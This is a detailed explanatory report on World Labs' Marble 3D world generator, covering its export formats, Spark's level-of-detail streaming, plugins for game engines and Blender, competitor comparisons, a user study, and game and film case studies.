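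A skilled programmer can get around many of these limits. World Labs' *Splat World* (2025) describes a virtual reality game whose developer, Daniel Skaale, wrote his own Unity tools to relight and animate Marble's splats. Players can make a wall ripple or break apart by shooting at it. Skaale laid out each environment on a grid of 10 by 10 metres and limited the number of splats so that the game ran smoothly. The case study is publicity for World Labs, but it shows that splats can move and that the difficulties come from the standard tools and information missing from the files.

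### What is lost in a mesh

Converting a world to a mesh gives other software the definite surfaces it needs. The converter has to give each surface an exact position, and sometimes no position is a good one. In a view through a kitchen window, for example, the splats for the glass blend with those for the garden, but a mesh has to have a surface at the pane, in the garden, or at both.

World Labs warns of uneven geometry, holes and "floater" surfaces that hang in the air. It says these defects are most common in thin or complicated structures, transparent or reflective surfaces, the sky, and areas that the input pictures didn't cover well. The woven baskets and copper kettles in the hobbit kitchen are therefore among the objects most likely to have them. Changing the format also doesn't remove the original lighting, so the shadow under the table probably remains as a dark patch on the mesh.

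The two high-quality meshes store colour differently. The vertex-coloured version has one colour at each triangle corner, and software blends the colours in between. A mesh of a million triangles has about half a million corners, so it loses any pattern finer than the spacing between them. The textured version wraps flat images around 600,000 triangles, so it can show details as fine as wood grain even though its shape is coarser. World Labs suggests trying both, because they can have artefacts in different places. Users can start up to four conversions an hour, and can only convert worlds they own.

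The collider mesh has lost far more detail, and World Labs says not to use it for display. For most purposes, the best combination is probably splats for appearance and the collider mesh for physics. The high-quality mesh makes sense when a project needs ordinary 3D surfaces and some repair work is acceptable.

### Video and enhancement

To make a video of a world, the user plans a camera path, and Marble renders the splats from each position along it. Since December 2025, users have been able to set the video's quality, resolution, aspect ratio, frame rate and compression format.

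World Labs says an optional enhancement step can then add detail, clean up artefacts and introduce movement, such as smoke above a chimney, while keeping the camera path and the structure of the world. World Labs has not explained the method. The step may use a video model to redraw the rendered frames, much as *Code World Model* uses a rough 3D layout to guide a video generator.

A fixed camera path is useful in film work because an actor already placed over the plain video should line up with the enhanced version without further adjustment. But the smoke exists only in the video, so the exported splats show a chimney without smoke, and two enhanced shots from different angles may show different plumes. World Labs' only evidence for the feature is its own before-and-after clips, so it is unclear how often enhancement changes things it should leave alone.

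### How Spark displays very large scenes

World Labs displays splats in web browsers with Spark, an open-source program that it first developed for internal use. Spark 2.0, released on 14 April 2026, added a level-of-detail system, which draws nearby things in more detail than distant ones. By default, Spark draws at most 500,000 to 2.5 million splats at once, depending on the device. Rubloff's *World Labs Releases Spark V2.0* gives the lower limit as the figure for phones. An ordinary Marble world has 2 million splats, which is within the upper limit but four times the lower one. Worlds that users build by joining many others can exceed both.

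One of World Labs' demonstrations is a cave with 73 million splats, as many as 36 ordinary Marble worlds have in total. The demonstration's settings limit Spark to drawing 1.5 million of them at a time, or about 2%.

#### Building the hierarchy

Before anyone visits the cave, Spark arranges the cave's splats into a tree, with the original splats at the bottom. It merges neighbouring splats into a larger one with roughly their combined shape and colour, then merges those larger splats, and continues until a single splat represents the entire cave.

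Spark has two methods for choosing which splats to merge. Tiny-LoD, the faster one, divides space into small cubes, merges the splats that share a cube, and repeats this with larger cubes. It takes one to three seconds for a million splats. Bhatt-LoD is slower but gives better results. It starts with the smallest splats and pairs each with a neighbour of similar size, shape and colour. It compares shapes using the Bhattacharyya distance, which measures how much two bell-shaped distributions overlap.

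Merging N splats in pairs until one remains creates N − 1 new splats. Spark removes the new ones that are hardly larger than the splats beneath them in the tree, and World Labs says the finished tree has 30 to 40% more splats than the original scene. For the cave, that would be 95 to 102 million splats.

#### Choosing the detail for a viewpoint

When a visitor looks around, Spark starts with the single splat at the top of the tree and calculates how large it would appear on the screen. It then repeatedly replaces the splat that would appear largest with the smaller splats beneath it in the tree. It leaves a splat alone if it covers less than one pixel or is one of the originals. Spark stops when the next replacement would exceed the limit.

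The table shows a made-up example with a limit of four splats, in which each splat splits into two.

| Largest splat on screen | What Spark does | Splats in the picture |
|---|---|---|
| Whole cave, 800 pixels | Replaces it with two of 500 and 300 pixels | 2 |
| 500 pixels | Replaces it with two of 350 and 200 pixels | 3 |
| 350 pixels | Replaces it with two of 250 and 150 pixels | 4 |
| 300 pixels | Stops, because a replacement would make five | 4 |

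Spark draws the splats of 300, 250, 200 and 150 pixels. If the visitor walks towards a wall, the splats there appear larger, so Spark splits them sooner and leaves other parts of the cave coarser. The amount of work depends mainly on the limit and hardly at all on the size of the cave. Because each splat changes separately, Spark avoids the visible jump when a program swaps a whole object for a more detailed version.

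Spark can also show the centre of the view in more detail than the rest. It treats splats at the edges and behind the visitor as smaller than they are, so it is less likely to split them. It doesn't track the visitor's eyes, so someone who looks sideways without turning their head will see the less detailed area.

#### Streaming the data

PLY files can be displayed gradually as they download, but they are very large. SPZ files are compact but can't be displayed until they have fully downloaded. World Labs therefore created a third format, RAD, which divides the tree into separately compressed chunks of about 65,000 splats, so the visitor can start viewing the cave before all of it has downloaded.

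The first chunk contains the largest splats, so a blurry version of the whole scene appears almost at once. Spark then downloads the chunks that would most improve the current view, three at a time. If the splats beneath a blob haven't arrived yet, Spark draws the blob itself. Iconem's *RAD (SparkJS / World Labs)*, a set of technical notes on the format, lists a 40-million-splat scan of Coit Tower in San Francisco at 1.2 GB. A typical chunk of that scene would be one or two megabytes.

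Spark also reserves graphics memory for a fixed number of splats, 16 million by default. This is enough for about 250 of the cave's 1,500 chunks. When the memory is full, Spark replaces chunks that the visitor hasn't needed recently with more useful ones. Several scenes can share this memory, so a developer can place many Marble worlds side by side and Spark will divide the available detail among them.

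World Labs gives two examples from outside developers. *Starspeed*, a browser game made partly with Marble, has environments with more than 100 million splats, and Fujiwara Ryo of HoloLab has shown scans of up to 40 million splats running on smartphones. These are good evidence that the method works at scale. One weakness is that RAD depends heavily on Spark. Iconem found that a RAD file doesn't record the region of space each chunk covers, so a converter for 3D map viewers has to read some data from every chunk before the first tile can appear.

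### Opening a world in other software

Most professional users will want to open a world in software they already have. World Labs has guides for two game engines, Unreal and Unity, and for Blender and Houdini, which artists use for modelling and visual effects. Meshes open in many standard 3D tools, but splats generally need a plugin.

| Software | Plugin | Points to note |
|---|---|---|
| Unreal | Akiya's 3D Gaussians | Takes PLY only; one-off payment |
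| Unreal | VIVE Mars Nova 3DGS | Takes PLY and SPZ; beta by invitation, for Unreal 5.4 to 5.6 |
| Unreal | Volinga | Takes PLY and its own format; paid |
| Unreal | Postshot | User first converts the PLY in a separate program; commercial use costs money |
| Unity | aras-p | Free; can draw several worlds in the wrong order |
| Blender | KIRI Engine | Free and actively maintained |
| Blender | Reshot AI | Some users find it easier and slightly faster than KIRI |
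| Blender | SplatForge | Paid; handles large splat counts well |
| Blender | Octane | Paid; adds shadows and reflections |
| Houdini | GSOPs | Can also animate splats and convert them to meshes |

For Unreal, a typical route is to download the PLY file, import it with Akiya's plugin, add the collider mesh and then adjust the lighting. World Labs advises against the free plugins from Luma and XVerse because neither company maintains them. XVerse's plugin also reduces the number of splats on import, which explains some complaints that worlds looked worse in Unreal than on Marble's website.

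World Labs' *Gaussian Splats in Unreal* reports tests by Tyler Lewis, who ran the same scenes through three of the plugins. Lewis preferred Akiya because it was simple and its relighting tools were enjoyable, but found that its shadows slowed the scene and caused visual artefacts. VIVE Mars ran best, though finished applications took longer to load. Volinga can light the splats according to the surface directions of a separate mesh, which reduced some of the visual noise. World Labs concluded that no plugin yet combined Akiya's image quality, VIVE Mars' performance and Volinga's editing tools. The comparison relies on one person's judgement, but World Labs had little reason to exaggerate the problems of putting its own files into Unreal.

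Displaying splats in Blender involves similar compromises. World Labs' *Exporting to Blender* explains that with Reshot AI, the splats block some of the lights and darken the scene. To avoid this, users can put the lights inside the room or stop the splats from casting shadows. SplatForge draws the splats separately from Blender's normal rendering, so an artist has to combine the two images afterwards.

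Marble's splat files are hardest to display on headsets. World Labs' Unity guide reports that files with 2 million splats crashed applications on the Quest 3, a standalone virtual reality headset. Files with 500,000 splats ran at about 12 frames a second in Unity and 19 in PlayCanvas, both far too slow for comfortable viewing. These figures predate Spark 2.0, so they are weak evidence of how it performs on the same headset.

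Support for splats improved during 2026. In November, Rubloff reported on StarLightGS, an open-source plugin that lets Unreal's own lights affect splats. By December, Blender 5.3 had its own splat format. The project page for the Houdini plugin GSOPs lists conversion to meshes and density volumes among the features of version 3.0. Importing a Marble world will probably get easier even if Marble's files stay the same, though better plugins can't recover information missing from the files.

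### The argument for explicit 3D files

World Labs' *3D as code* (2026) explains the company's emphasis on files by comparing a 3D scene to a computer program. A language model asked to sort a million numbers would do better to write a sorting program, which people can inspect, test and run again without the model. If the model instead read the list and wrote it out again in order, it might make mistakes, and nobody could check its method.

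World Labs' essay compares a system that generates a world frame by frame to a language model that sorts numbers itself instead of writing code to sort them. In this analogy, the 3D scene is the code and the simulation engine is the chip that runs it. A frame-by-frame system may produce excellent images, but no other program can open the world behind them. A 3D file lets a designer correct a wall and lets a physics engine handle collisions with methods engineers have refined for decades. It also gives several players, or robots built by different companies, a shared description of the same room.

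The comparison to code is persuasive about storage and sharing, but splats lack two qualities of good code: compactness and parts with names that a programmer can search for. A Marble export is a list of two million blobs, with no labels to show which ones form a table. It is more like a compiled program, which runs reliably on other machines but is difficult to read or modify. A Chisel layout of boxes and walls is much closer to source code.

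Vincent Sitzmann, a computer vision researcher at MIT, raises a deeper objection. *The Revolutionary Implications of World Models* (Woods, 2026) quotes his view that world models "skirt all conventional intermediate representations", including 3D reconstruction, and directly solve a much more general problem. Sitzmann's article applies the "bitter lesson", Richard Sutton's observation that general methods using more computing power have tended to beat methods built on human ideas about a problem. On this view, splats and meshes are human ideas that a large enough model can do without.

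Some evidence supports this. TechTalks' *The promise and limitations of DeepMind’s Genie 3* (2025) points out that Genie 3 keeps its worlds consistent without an explicit 3D representation. World Labs' own RTFM doesn't use one either, and the company describes the model's way of representing and drawing scenes as learned "rather than being hand-engineered". RTFM can produce moving reflections, which fixed-colour splats can't. *World Labs Announces RealTime Frame Model (RTFM)*, a trade news article, describes RTFM's design as in line with the bitter lesson.

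Brown University's *The flavor of the bittersweet lesson for computer vision* (2026) disputes Sitzmann's assumption that the only purpose of computer vision is to help a machine act. This matters for Marble because many of its users want the 3D scene itself. A studio that wants to put a Marble room into Unreal needs a file, even if a robot trained entirely inside a frame-by-frame model may never need one. Sitzmann's argument gives little reason to expect the studio's needs to change.

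The objection is a stronger challenge to how Marble generates its worlds. A future model could represent a room internally in a form no person can read, and produce splats or a mesh only when a user asks for them. People and programs would still need a common 3D format, as World Labs' essay argues, but the AI would no longer need to use that format to generate the room. The essay allows for such mixtures, since it presents RTFM as a learned renderer that could add reflections and shadows to a simple 3D structure.

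## How Marble compares with other systems in side-by-side tests

World Labs published no quality scores when it launched Marble, so most of the evidence on how it compares with other systems comes from competitors. Between November 2025 and August 2026, Meta, Tencent and the Chinese map service Amap each compared Marble with their own generators. They largely agree that a Marble world looks very good near the visitor's starting point and worse farther away, and that users can't select and move a single object. However, they based these judgments on pictures they chose themselves, and none of them gave Marble a score.

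### Quality near the starting point and farther away

Meta published the first comparison on 24 November 2025, twelve days after Marble's general release. *WorldGen* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that makes game environments from text and plans the whole environment before building any of it. A language model turns the prompt into settings for a program that lays out terrain and plain boxes. An image generator makes a picture from that layout, and another model converts the picture into a mesh. WorldGen then splits the mesh into objects and regenerates each one in finer detail. With enough chips, this takes about five minutes, which is similar to Marble's generation time.

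Wang and colleagues rendered a central view of their own medieval village and gave it to Marble as an image prompt. The shapes and textures in Marble's world were high-quality near that view but got worse once the camera had moved about 3 to 5 metres. Meta's village measures roughly 50 by 50 metres and, according to the team, stays consistent throughout. A circle with a radius of 3 to 5 metres would cover 1 to 3% of that area.

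The test favoured WorldGen because Meta's system had planned the entire village, while Marble got one picture and had to invent everything behind the nearest houses. To get a particular layout, a Marble user can supply several images or build it from blocks in Chisel. Wang and colleagues describe giving Marble only the one view, though they mention "different configurations" without specifying them. The distance they report is also approximate, because Marble didn't scale its exports to real-world units until January 2026, and they don't explain how they measured metres in a Marble world. They acknowledge that a direct comparison is "not straightforward" and that splats make Marble's scenes look more photorealistic.

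Tencent Hunyuan's *HY-World 2.0* (April 2026) reports a better-controlled test, comparing the company's open generator with Marble 1.0 as it worked on 30 March. For one group of scenes, both systems started from identical panoramas, so any difference came from how they turned the panorama into 3D. For another group, both started from the same ordinary image. Tencent found that Marble's output became badly blurred and lost geometry when the viewpoint changed a lot. It says its own system rendered fences, cars, furniture, mountains and arcade machines better.

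Tencent's HY-World 2.0 also begins with a panorama, and its design suggests why distance is a problem. It then plans up to 35 camera routes through the scene, including some that circle large objects and some that fly overhead. A video model generates what a camera would see along each route, and the system fits splats to all of those views together. When Tencent fitted splats to the panorama alone, the scene had large holes and looked poor. Ordinary routes removed most of the large faults, but the backs and sides of a car, a cabin and an arcade machine stayed incomplete until Tencent added routes that circled them.

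World Labs hasn't disclosed how Marble fills such gaps, so this experiment can't explain Marble's blur. It does show that a system has to add a lot to a panorama before a visitor can walk far into it, which takes time. Tencent gives the total as 10 minutes, but the stage times it lists add up to 712 seconds, nearly 12 minutes, on Nvidia H20 chips. Marble takes about five and a half minutes to make a standard world from one image.

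Two tests from the summer of 2026 had similar results. *ABot-3DWorld 0* (Sun, Tang and colleagues, 2026) presents a generator meant for a consumer map service and compares it with Marble and HY-World 2.0 on indoor, street, scenic and aerial scenes, giving each system the same inputs. The paper reports that both rivals left blind spots in areas the input barely covered, blurred fine structures, and distorted shapes seen from far outside the original viewpoint. It also reports that the new generator was clearly better on reflective water and on signs with writing.

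In August 2026, Tencent compared six systems in *Agentic 3D Open-World Generation at Scale*, the report that introduced its WorldClaw generator. Each system made a medieval village, and Tencent printed four ground-level views of each. Tencent found that Marble's individual views were visually rich, but that distant regions were incomplete or distorted and surfaces could break up into separate splats at close range. The breakup is probably due to the format, since moving close to a surface magnifies each splat and the file holds no finer detail to replace it.

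All of these teams had a reason to look for faults in Marble, but the loss of quality with distance is probably real, since World Labs itself warns customers that the far corner of a room may be less crisp than its centre. The tests provide much less evidence about how fast the quality falls. Only Meta gave a distance, based on one outdoor scene, and the result might be quite different in a closed room, where a visitor can't walk far from the middle.

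### How closely Marble follows the pictures it receives

Tencent reports in *HY-World 2.0* that Marble usually departed from the input even in regions that the panorama or image covered. In the hobbit kitchen, for example, a kettle plainly visible in the panorama would look different in the finished world. Such mistakes are harder to excuse than blur in a far corner because the user's picture clearly shows what should be there. The test with identical panoramas rules out the simplest explanation, that Marble had generated a different panorama.

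Sun and colleagues saw the biggest gap between Marble and their own system when they supplied several photographs of one place. Their published example has five photographs, a plan of where the cameras stood, and views of each system's result from three new positions. They write that Marble "seems to discard the original geometric and photometric evidence" and to invent more, and they say the same about casual video. Their system first works out the camera poses from the photographs and builds a 3D model of what they show. It then makes a panorama from that model, so the known shapes can guide the later steps.

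It isn't known whether Marble still uses the original photographs once it has made a panorama. Discarding them would explain the result that Sun and colleagues describe, but so would a mistake in how Marble fitted the five photographs together. The team could also have picked an unusually bad result. One scene from a competitor makes it somewhat more likely that Marble discards the photographs, but doesn't settle the question.

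How much these changes matter depends on the job. A game designer who wants a convincing old kitchen may not mind if Marble changes the kettles, but such errors would matter a great deal to someone who uploads photographs of their own kitchen to plan a renovation, and a polished rendering could hide them.

### Scenes without separate objects

Both Meta and Tencent criticise Marble for producing a whole scene as one piece. WorldGen and WorldClaw build their villages from separate textured meshes, so a designer can delete a cart or replace a roof without changing the street. Wang and colleagues add that game engines need special software to display splats, and that splats are "orders of magnitude slower" to draw than well-optimised meshes. They give no timings, and they don't mention that Marble had offered mesh export since its general release. But the exported mesh is still one undivided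 surface, so the criticism about separate objects still applies.

Wang and colleagues have a weaker case when they count compatibility with game engines as a clear advantage for WorldGen, because a Marble mesh opens in the same engines. The Marble mesh is undivided, though, and has the holes and uneven surfaces that World Labs warns about. WorldGen's clean, divided mesh matters most to a team that plans to edit the scene heavily.

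*WorldAct* (2026) describes a method for converting a finished one-piece world into separate objects, regenerating each one so that it is more complete. The researchers tried it on six Marble scenes, then asked 20 people to rate anonymised pictures from one to five. They also had the language model GPT-5.5 rate 50 pairs of scene pictures and 50 pairs of object pictures.

| Rating | Original Marble scene | After conversion |
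|---|---|---|
| Completeness of object surfaces, people | 2.58 | 3.93 |
| Completeness of object surfaces, GPT-5.5 | 2.24 | 3.20 |
| Naturalness of the scene, people | 4.20 | 3.78 |
| Naturalness of the scene, GPT-5.5 | 3.06 | 2.78 |

People rated Marble's scenes high for naturalness but its individual objects low for completeness. This would make sense if Marble generates only as much of each object as the scene needs. A chair against a wall would then look fine in place but have no back when pulled out. Converting the scenes improved the objects but made the scenes look less natural, probably because the regenerated objects matched their surroundings less well. A studio that converts Marble worlds this way will probably need to repair the overall look afterwards.

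These ratings are more useful than the competitors' comments because the raters didn't know which version they were seeing. *WorldAct* also started from Marble scenes, so making them look bad as a whole would have done little to help the paper. Still, six scenes is a small sample. The ratings also compare Marble scenes with altered copies of those scenes, so they don't show whether another generator would have scored higher than 4.20.

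### World Labs' answers to the complaints

World Labs offers three ways to get a larger area of good quality: the Expand tool, the Compose tool, and Marble 1.1 Plus. No published comparison reports trying any of them.

Marble 1.1 Plus came out on 2 April 2026, more than four months after Meta's test and three days after the date Tencent gives for the version it used. For its WorldClaw comparison, Tencent doesn't say which version of Marble it ran. Sun and colleagues ran every system at its default settings, through its public interface or open-source release. The World API doesn't include Expand or Compose, so their test of Marble couldn't have used either.

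The three tools may not have changed the results. Expand is the most promising, since it can also clean up blurry regions. But it works only once per world, so a user who improved one side of the village would have to stitch in the rest.

Compose would put a sharp starting area wherever the user placed a new world. If Meta's higher figure is right, each world stays good for 5 metres in every direction. The largest square that fits inside a circle of that radius has an area of 50 square metres, so a village of 2,500 square metres would take about 50 worlds. At 1,580 credits each, these would cost 79,000 credits, and the user would have to line up all the streets by hand. Compose is much more reasonable for a house with five rooms, where walls hide the joins.

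Marble 1.1 Plus has a different weakness as a reply. World Labs says it produces bigger worlds, but the extra space could be as blurry as the old edges. A simple test would give versions 1.0, 1.1 and 1.1 Plus the same panorama, move a camera outwards one metre at a time, and ask people to rate each view without knowing which version made it. None of the competitors ran this test.

None of the three tools addresses the complaint about objects. Compose moves whole worlds, and Expand enlarges a world that is still a single piece. Even furniture models placed separately in Chisel end up merged into the scene.

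### How much the competitors' verdicts are worth

Amap's other report, AMAP CV Lab's *ABot-Earth 0.5* (2026), describes a system that turns satellite pictures into 3D landscapes seen from the air, and lists Google Earth and Marble as its commercial rivals. Participants in its user study rated ABot-Earth and Google Earth on geometry, texture and overall appearance, but the report gives no ratings for Marble and shows none of its output. It compares Marble only in a table of features, where Marble is listed as an "open platform", although in the text it is described as a black box with limited export options. The criticism of its export options is too harsh, given the range of files Marble exports.

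In the study of ABot-Earth and Google Earth, participants rated Google Earth higher for accurate shapes and surface detail but preferred the overall appearance of ABot-Earth's generated landscapes. Good colours and lighting can apparently make up for worse geometry, so preferring one picture in any side-by-side test doesn't show which system got the shapes right.

The table sets out what each published test involved.

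| Source | Date | Marble version | Input | Scenes | How judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | November 2025 | Not stated; 1.0 by date | One view of WorldGen's own village | One | The team's description of pictures |
| *HY-World 2.0* | April 2026 | 1.0 | Same panoramas; same images | A selection | The team's description of pictures |
| *WorldAct* | May 2026 | Not stated | Finished Marble worlds | Six | 20 people and GPT-5.5 |
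| *ABot-Earth 0.5* | June 2026 | None | None | None | Table of features |
| Sun and colleagues | July 2026 | Not stated | Same inputs; also photo sets and video | A selection | The team's description of pictures |
| *Agentic 3D Open-World Generation at Scale* | August 2026 | Not stated | Prompts on one theme, reworded for each system | One theme | The team's description of four views each |

In every comparison of generators described here, the team that ran it rated its own system best, and each new team found faults in earlier systems that their developers hadn't reported. Tencent wrote in April that HY-World 2.0 kept its structure and detail where Marble blurred. Three months later, Sun and colleagues found the same blind spots, blur and distortion in HY-World 2.0 as in Marble. Meta described WorldGen's scenes as diverse, but Tencent reported in August that WorldGen's village was rather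 flat, with little variety between views. These teams may all be honest about what they saw, since a team knows its own system's strengths and tends to choose scenes that need them.

Sun and colleagues report scores only for ABot-3DWorld 0 and HY-World 2.0, not for Marble. The gap between the two was small on four automated measures of image quality and resemblance to the input.

| Measure, all scenes | HY-World 2.0 | ABot-3DWorld 0 |
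|---|---|---|
| Q-Align (image quality) | 4.08 | 4.04 |
| CLIP-IQA+ (image quality) | 0.535 | 0.547 |
| Laion-Aes (attractiveness) | 5.31 | 5.49 |
| CLIP-I (resemblance to the input) | 0.911 | 0.917 |

HY-World 2.0 and ABot-3DWorld 0 score within about 3% of each other on every measure, and HY-World 2.0 is slightly ahead on the first. Yet the same report says its pictures show "consistent advantages" for ABot-3DWorld 0 in coverage, sharpness and structure. Automated measures could easily miss a hole behind a sofa, so the pictures may well show differences that the scores don't. But if Marble's scores had been this close, readers would probably give less weight to the unfavourable pictures of it.

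In *HY-World 2.0*, Tencent compares its system with Marble only through pictures, although it used other measures elsewhere in the report. It scored its view generator against four open systems by comparing their 3D points with reconstructions of real scenes, and it used human preferences to choose between versions of its own model. Tencent explains that common automated measures often disagree with what people see, which is a good reason to use human judges for the comparison with Marble too. In the abstract, it calls HY-World's results comparable to Marble's, but in the comparison section it says that HY-World outperforms Marble in detail and consistency.

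The choice of scene also matters. Tencent's WorldClaw team and Meta both used a medieval village, which suits systems that plan large outdoor areas. WorldClaw starts by designing the terrain, and Tencent criticised Marble for lacking organised regions and showing mostly buildings and plants. A furnished room would have been closer to what Marble usually makes. Sun and colleagues write that Marble "dominates indoor scenes" but covers cities poorly. Their praise is more credible than their criticism because it helps a competitor.

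In the August test, Tencent also adapted the prompt's wording to each system's input format. This may have been necessary, but a longer or more suitable prompt can change what appears in a scene, so the wording could account for some of the village features that Tencent faults Marble for missing. Tencent doesn't report how many villages it generated with each system before choosing the ones to print.

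Buyers can use the competitors' tests to decide where to look for problems: far from the starting point, behind objects, and in worlds made from several photographs. The tests are too weak to rank the systems. Tencent released HY-World 2.0's weights and code, so an independent group could repeat Tencent's comparison with a current version of Marble and judges with no stake in the result.

### What independent users reported

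*From Prompts to Worlds* (Pyae, 2026) is a study of Marble by a researcher at Chulalongkorn University in Thailand who had no rival product to promote. The 24 participants were aged 18 to 34 and mostly students. They knew tools such as ChatGPT but had little experience of virtual reality. Each made whatever world they liked using only text prompts, thinking aloud as they worked, and then filled in questionnaires. The study came out in March 2026, before Marble 1.1, so the participants must have used the original model.

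Participants gave Marble an average of 64 out of 100 on the System Usability Scale, a standard questionnaire, slightly below the usual benchmark of 68. Individual scores ranged from 35 to 95. Participants rated presence, the feeling of being inside a place, at an average of 3.92 on a seven-point scale. The lowest-rated item, at 3.29, was whether the world felt like a stable place comparable to somewhere real. Participants were more positive about wanting to continue using the system, which they rated 3.83 out of 5 on average.

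The comments fit the competitors' main finding. Several participants were impressed at first, and one said Marble "got the prompt pretty well, pretty much spot on". After exploring for longer, some found the worlds rough or incomplete. Pyae calls this pattern episodic presence, meaning that people felt they were somewhere for short moments, until they noticed something that broke the effect. Blur away from the starting point could be one cause, but participants also complained about lag, confusing controls and missing characters.

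Characters were missing partly because of what participants asked for. One participant began with a family gathering at Christmas and later asked for exactly one table, some sofas and three people sitting on them, which Marble didn't reliably produce. Another asked for a robot praying to the Buddha. World Labs warns that Marble doesn't handle people well, so these prompts tested it outside its intended use. The prompts are still a fair guide to what new users want, and to how disappointed those who haven't read the instructions may be.

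Pyae found a more general problem with describing space in text. Participants could easily ask for a mood, a culture or a kind of building, and Marble usually interpreted these requests correctly. They had much more trouble controlling the layout, the scale and the number of objects. To improve a world, they mostly added things to the prompt, such as beach chairs or night-time, even when they disliked the arrangement. One participant's second world looked no different from the first despite several additions, so he rewrote the prompt from scratch and got what he wanted.

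Waiting made this kind of trial and error harder. Worlds took 8 to 16 minutes to generate, and some took more than 30. World Labs currently estimates about five and a half minutes for a world from text. Some participants couldn't tell whether Marble was still working, and others couldn't find the button for reusing a prompt. Pyae concludes that people stopped refining their worlds mainly because of the waiting and the interface, since they still had ideas to try.

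The study tested only Marble, so it can't show whether Tencent's or Meta's worlds would have felt more solid to the same people. Participants viewed the worlds on ordinary computer screens, where a strong sense of presence is harder to achieve than in a headset. They were also limited to text, so they couldn't use Chisel, which World Labs built for the problem that gave them the most trouble. Repeating the study with Chisel would show whether beginners can use boxes and walls to put the table where they want it, or whether they find the 3D tool harder than the prompt.

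## Games, film and design: reports from users

The beginners in Pyae's study used only text prompts. Professional users combine Marble with image generators, game engines and a lot of manual work, so their projects better show what Marble can contribute to finished work.

World Labs or its partners published most of the accounts of these projects. The company's showcase page, *Marble Labs*, lists 17 case studies, and a team that gave up on Marble halfway through would be unlikely to appear there. The accounts show that a use is possible, and anyone can check by playing several of the games in a browser. The accounts leave out budgets, discarded worlds and any comparable project made without Marble, so readers can't use them to judge how common a use is or whether it saves money.

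### Games and interactive stories

ICARE is a browser game in which Icarus travels through surreal places and returns lost tools to Leonardo da Vinci, Nikola Tesla, Frida Kahlo and others. The studio WithLore made it in collaboration with World Labs. World Labs' *How WithLore Built ICARE* (2026) lists a core team of three: Loic Picon on art and animation, Nicholas Hildebrandt on environments and interface design, and Sunz Kim on engineering and technical art. They finished the game in about two months.

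Marble supplied the environments. The team skipped the usual stage of painting concept art and walked around each idea in 3D before deciding whether to keep it. Spark then streamed the worlds to the player's browser. The characters, props, terrain and gameplay ran as conventional graphics in Three.js, a programming library for showing 3D scenes on web pages. ElevenLabs generated the voices, Suno generated the music, and the coding assistants Codex and Claude Code helped with the programming.

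WithLore estimates that the game would have taken closer to a year with its earlier methods, which would make the new approach about six times as fast. But the studio never built the game the old way to compare. The saving also comes from the whole set of tools, and the coding assistants may account for much of it. World Labs doesn't mention any problems or say how many people the earlier methods would have needed.

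*The Shadow of the Czar* is more informative because its maker has talked about the difficulties. James C. Kane, an artist and web game developer, made this black-and-white detective story in partnership with World Labs. According to World Labs' *'The Shadow of the Czar'* (2025), Kane took six weeks to get from concept to a "vertical slice", a short, polished sample of a larger game.

Kane started with public-domain film noir stills, used open-source image models to remove the actors and create variations, then uploaded the pictures to Marble. In XR AI Spotlight's *Tools and Workflows for Shipping Web Games*, an interview published outside World Labs' site, Kane recalls getting a fairly high-quality scene within three or four minutes of uploading an image.

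Turning those scenes into a game took much longer. Kane joined alleys, shopfronts and overlooks into an outdoor area about half a kilometre across. A browser could not draw all of it at once, and Spark 2.0, which now handles large scenes automatically, was still months from release. So he divided the area into eight zones that load and unload as the player moves, and added a low-detail setting for weaker computers. He also converted some ordinary 3D models into splats, including a train with 4.5 million polygons, which became a file of about 1 MB.

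He wrote the script, shot live-action video against a green screen, and voiced every character before changing the voices with ElevenLabs. He built a motion-capture app for a Quest headset and trained a small neural network to recognise the runes that players draw in the finale. Because Three.js isn't a game engine, he also had to write the systems that coordinate dialogue, sound and animation. James Walker designed the captions and titles, and Noah Ilbery helped clean up and join the splats.

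World Labs quotes Kane as saying that Marble "lets one person do what used to take an entire team". That seems a little generous to Marble, since Kane had at least two helpers and did a lot of the work without it. In the interview, he calls AI a game changer "especially on the code side".

The worst problems came in editing. Kane told XR AI Spotlight that it was hard to select an object without also grabbing whatever stood behind it, and hard to leave a straight edge after deleting something. Both problems would be expected in a file made of soft blobs with no labels. Kane would like to regenerate one part of a finished world without changing the rest. At launch, the game still needed work to suit phones or virtual reality headsets.

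Rosebud AI runs a platform where people make browser games by describing them in ordinary language. Its developers used Marble for a multiplayer game in the style of Simon Says. World Labs' *From World Generation to Multiplayer* (2025) describes the process. The developers generated several scenes in Marble, joined them, and exported a collider mesh for the combined scene. They uploaded the splats and the mesh to a Rosebud template that already had a camera, controls and game logic. Rosebud's AI assistant, Rosie, then added the player's abilities, objectives and visual effects.

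Jason Agbebaku of Rosebud says that people can create a world, add gameplay and share it "all within minutes". World Labs does not say how long the demonstration took, and it acknowledges that exporting, stitching and setting up the physics were still manual steps. Several people could play in the finished world together, but only one could edit it.

VIVERSE, a platform for building and sharing 3D worlds, made three small games with Marble. World Labs' *Building Worlds Together* (2025) reports that two of them, *Whiskerport* and *Whiskerhill*, began as existing Marble demonstration worlds. These two games show what developers can add to a good world, but not how many attempts it takes to generate one. The third, *Clockwork Conspiracy*, began with a new prompt for a steampunk room with clocks on the walls and pipes throughout.

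For all three games, the creators imported the splats into the PlayCanvas engine and added the interactive parts themselves: portals between scenes in *Whiskerport*, objects to collect and a simple quest in *Whiskerhill*, and puzzles in *Clockwork Conspiracy*. The team also had to set up collision boundaries and adjust performance for phones. World Labs doesn't say how long any of the games took in total, but it quotes Matt Cool, a web developer who says he can go from an image to a prototype with physics and avatars in under an hour. That is plausible, since Marble needs only a few minutes and VIVERSE already has avatars, but turning such a prototype into a finished game would take much more work.

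### Why a background is easier than a playable level

Rosebud tells its users that a world model quickly provides a game's setting but not its movement, objectives, interaction or multiplayer. World Labs also needed other software when it made its own game, *Robot Roommates*, a multiplayer hangout on a starship. Marble generated the ship's interior, while a physics program, Rapier, handled movement and collisions, and another program, Socket.IO, synchronized the players' screens.

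Suppose a film and a game both use the hobbit kitchen. The film's director wants a shot of an actor at the table. The camera can stay within a metre or two of the point from which Marble generated the view, where the picture is usually sharpest. The cupboards don't have to open. If the back of the dresser is blurred, the director can keep it out of the frame, and a bump in the kitchen floor doesn't matter because the actor is standing on the studio floor.

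The game's designer has much less control over what people see than a film crew does, because players like to look behind dressers and walk into corners. The doorway has to be wide enough for the character, and a stray piece of the collider mesh could trap someone by the hearth. The layout also has to make the game enjoyable. If a troll is supposed to chase the player round the table, there must be room to run, and a prompt about baskets and kettles doesn't include that requirement. The kitchen also has to run smoothly on whatever computer or phone the player owns, while a film crew can use one powerful machine and reshoot the scene if something goes wrong.

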